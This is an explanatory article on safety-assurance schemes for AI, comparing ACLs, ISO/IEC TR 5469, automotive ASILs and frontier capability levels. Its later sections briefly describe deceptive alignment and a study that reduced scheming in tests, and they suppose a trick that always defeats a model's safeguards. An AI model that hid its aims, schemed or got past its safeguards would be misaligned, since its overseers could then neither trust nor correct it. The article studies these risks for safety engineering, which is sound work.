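Adelard wanted autonomy and criticality to determine the level, but did not specify which ACL needs which level. Level 1 includes a measured reliability, so even an advisory tool would need its reliability measured, though the result would not necessarily have to be high. Some researchers would insist on something like level 3, because they find it unacceptable for an AI product to make safety-critical decisions that it can't explain. A regulator who agreed would have to bar most neural networks from uses in the bottom right of the ACL table, however well they performed in tests.

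In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. According to Adelard's 2026 route map, the paper's categories relate the AI's autonomy to how a failure would affect the plant's safety functions. Adelard built on this scheme and rated risk by autonomy as follows.

| Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
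|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are relative. Adelard warns that a system that only informs or advises could still pose a high risk if it misled operators during a critical decision. It recommends trying assurance techniques on systems up to "limited control" before attempting full autonomy.

A second table combines the consequences of a failure with how easily anyone would notice it.

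| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if a conventional monitor would catch it or a person would find it obvious. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong answers, which may go unnoticed until they cause problems elsewhere in the plant. This distinction improves on the 2021 table, because detectability largely determines whether a simple monitor or a human supervisor can help.

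Adelard left the AI's failure rate out of the table because it may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data, and because retraining can change it. A scheme that decides how much evidence a system needs can't start from the failure rate, which the evidence is supposed to establish, even though risk normally means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The car industry's levels, described below, also leave it out. The omission would be a problem if a regulator used the table to decide whether to accept a finished system, because a good classifier would have no advantage over a poor one. The 2023 pilot's advice to assume that the AI fails has the same drawback.

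By 2026 Adelard had also turned against discrete levels of assurance challenge. It argues that the difficulty depends on the kind of AI and how well people can understand and verify it, and that research keeps changing both. It describes four broad groups instead:

- systems with minimal direct effect on safety
- safety-related systems that monitors can keep within safe limits
- safety-related systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable, for example because the plant has a safe state to fall back on
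- safety-critical systems that the licensee can justify only by showing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable

These groups fit the technology better than ACLs, but a licensee would find it harder to specify one in a purchase order.

### Where the AI sits: ISO/IEC TR 5469

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 instead starts with where engineers use the AI in relation to an electronic safety system. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

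| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can't |
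| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The technology class depends on whether existing safety standards can handle the AI. Developers can build and review class I technology using only those standards. For class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify other methods for the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

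At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At every other level, the AI must finish learning before it enters service. Class II technology then also needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and class III has no known route to acceptance. Whether a neural network can be accepted at these levels therefore depends almost entirely on whether an assessor judges the additional methods sufficient and puts it in class II. The class reflects the state of engineering knowledge as much as the network itself, so the same network could move from class III to class II when somebody publishes a better test.

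Neither scale accounts for how severe a failure would be. The guard on a packaging machine and the shutdown system of a chemical plant could both be A1, class II. The SIL still has to come from a hazard analysis, so TR 5469 is better seen as a supplement to SILs than as an alternative. It helps engineers decide whether the techniques for a given SIL can be applied at all.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is supposed to contain requirements, whereas the technical report it succeeds only informs. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes Part 1 as intended for use alongside existing safety standards and covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. Comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026. The series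 was still under development in October, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). The delay also affects IEC 61508, because the 2025 draft of its third edition relies on TS 22440 for class II.

The hydrogen paper points out that engineers can already deploy AI at level D, but this holds only if the AI is actually separated from safety. Suppose software predicts where leaking gas will spread, and an operator delays an evacuation because the screen shows a clear corridor. Even if the software is isolated from every electronic safety system, it has affected safety through the operator. Level C would be a more accurate classification for a tool that people rely on in this way.

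### Automotive levels

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers derive the level from how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where a fault would matter, and how easily a driver could prevent harm. Headlights typically need ASIL B, and a possible loss of braking on all wheels needs ASIL D.

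ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds AI to this framework. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and systematic faults, ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing is broken but a camera or other complex sensor isn't good enough for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 supplies the life cycle and safety requirements for the AI itself. That life cycle is closer to AMLAS than to a table of techniques. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as starting with a safety argument, after which developers derive requirements from several sources, including the definition of the input space and any weaknesses that appear in operation.

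A driverless car is likely to need the highest level, partly because there is no driver to prevent harm. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) cites perception for autonomous driving as an example of an ASIL D function and calls compliance a major hurdle. It proposes a verifiable monitor that detects when the AI has failed and triggers a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison of architectures showed that such a monitor is much harder to build when it also has to locate pedestrians.

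The figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour usually quoted for ASIL D is a target for random hardware failures. Applied to learned perception in a car averaging 30 miles an hour, it would permit one dangerous failure in three billion miles. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about nine billion failure-free miles, more than 30 times Waymo's driverless total through June 2026. A level designed for hardware therefore can't serve as a test target for a neural network, and the network's safety case needs a different basis.

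### The weld classifier and a driverless car compared

The schemes disagree noticeably when applied to real systems. The placings below are judgements, and an assessor could defend others.

| | Weld classifier that clears films on its own | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance challenge level (2021) | ACL4, if its criticality is medium | ACL4 |
| Consequence and detectability (2026) | Medium: minor impact, misses hard to notice | High |
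| TR 5469 usage level | C | A1 |
| TR 5469 technology class | II or III | II or III |

The ACL depends on how much the AI decides, and it is high for the weld classifier because nobody looks at most of the films it clears. If a radiographer read every film and used the classifier only for advice, the classifier would drop to ACL2. TR 5469 bases its usage level on the AI's place in the system, and the classifier's level is low because it isn't part of an electronic safety system. A missed defect may eventually cause a leak that other systems have to deal with, which resembles TR 5469's example for level C.

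The same difference appears if engineers give the car a conventional backup that covers every relevant hazard. The learned driver then only affects how often the backup has to act, so its TR 5469 usage level falls from A1 to C. But its ACL would fall only to ACL3, even if an assessor now rated its criticality as low, because the car still drives itself. A developer free to choose between the schemes would have a strong incentive to pick TR 5469.

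The levels are also a poor guide to how much testing a system needs. Both systems are at ACL4, but the weld classifier must detect 29 defects out of 29 to support its target, while the car needs 275 million miles without a death to match the human rate. Those numbers come from the targets and the failure-free rule. A grading scheme can reasonably be used to set how independent the assessors should be and how closely they should examine the training data, but the numerical target has to come from the hazard analysis.

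### Capability levels for general-purpose models

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models also use levels. Feakins and colleagues see Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as potentially analogous to SILs, citing the companies' 2024 and 2025 frameworks. These levels specify dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards needed once a model has them. The researchers think industry standards for the individual hazards would be useful, despite the reservations about SILs.

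SILs and capability levels have a similar structure, since a higher level requires more protection in both. However, a SIL is based on how much risk the system must remove to reach a tolerable level, while a capability level is based on what the model can do. A capability level triggers safeguards but doesn't by itself set how often they may fail, so there is even less basis for reading it as a failure probability than the buyer of SIL 3 software has for reading the SIL that way.

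Feakins and colleagues also criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have drafted for such models. Most of these drafts argue, at the time of release, that tests have found no unacceptable danger. Feakins and colleagues want arguments that cover a model's whole life, as in other industries. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because it passed its tests. They also object that one published template offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two.

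Their own case study uses Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its aims differ from its developers'. The other is the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

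A simple example of the reasoning concerns a model's ability to help with weapons. This ability comes partly from the training data, which are too vast for developers to remove it completely. Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse, but imperfectly, so developers also train it to reason about safety rules before answering. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and record that decision.

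This is a clear way to organise the evidence, and it would expose a developer who had thought only about the final tests. But the evidence comes from published research on various models, so the case study illustrates a method and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. The top goal has no probability or confidence level. The paper's most quantitative example is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training method reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Turning those rates into a probability of failure in service would require knowing how often users create similar situations.

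### Why a reliability claim is out of reach for an open-ended model

That missing information is the operational profile. A general-purpose model has no stable profile, because people keep finding new uses for it. Some of them also try to make it fail, a problem that a weld-inspection classifier doesn't face because welds don't adapt to it. Suppose one request in a million uses a trick that always defeats the model's safeguards. The probability of failure per request is then at least 10⁻⁶. If somebody publishes the trick and it spreads to one request in 1,000, that minimum rises to 10⁻³, although the model hasn't changed.

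There is also no agreed definition of failure. One proposal is to count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches such a threshold, and who decides. Adelard points out that failures of generative AI also include more ordinary unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination, that no specification mentions. Until people agree on what to count, two testers could watch the same 299 conversations and report different numbers of failures.

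Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify further obstacles. Developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training, so they can't list all its hazards in advance. Testers often have no correct answer to compare the model's output with, and can claim only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Those people or software may never have been formally assessed either. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

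All of this is easier when the task is narrow. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that measures such as an AI agent's rate of unsafe actions could provide quantitative evidence for functional safety. Suppose a chemical plant uses a language model to draft maintenance orders. The plant fixes the model's version, defines failure as an order that would isolate the wrong valve, and draws test jobs at random from its records. If the model drafts 299 orders without a failure, this supports a failure probability below 10⁻² per order at 95% confidence. The claim applies only to that version of the model, used for the same task at the same plant.
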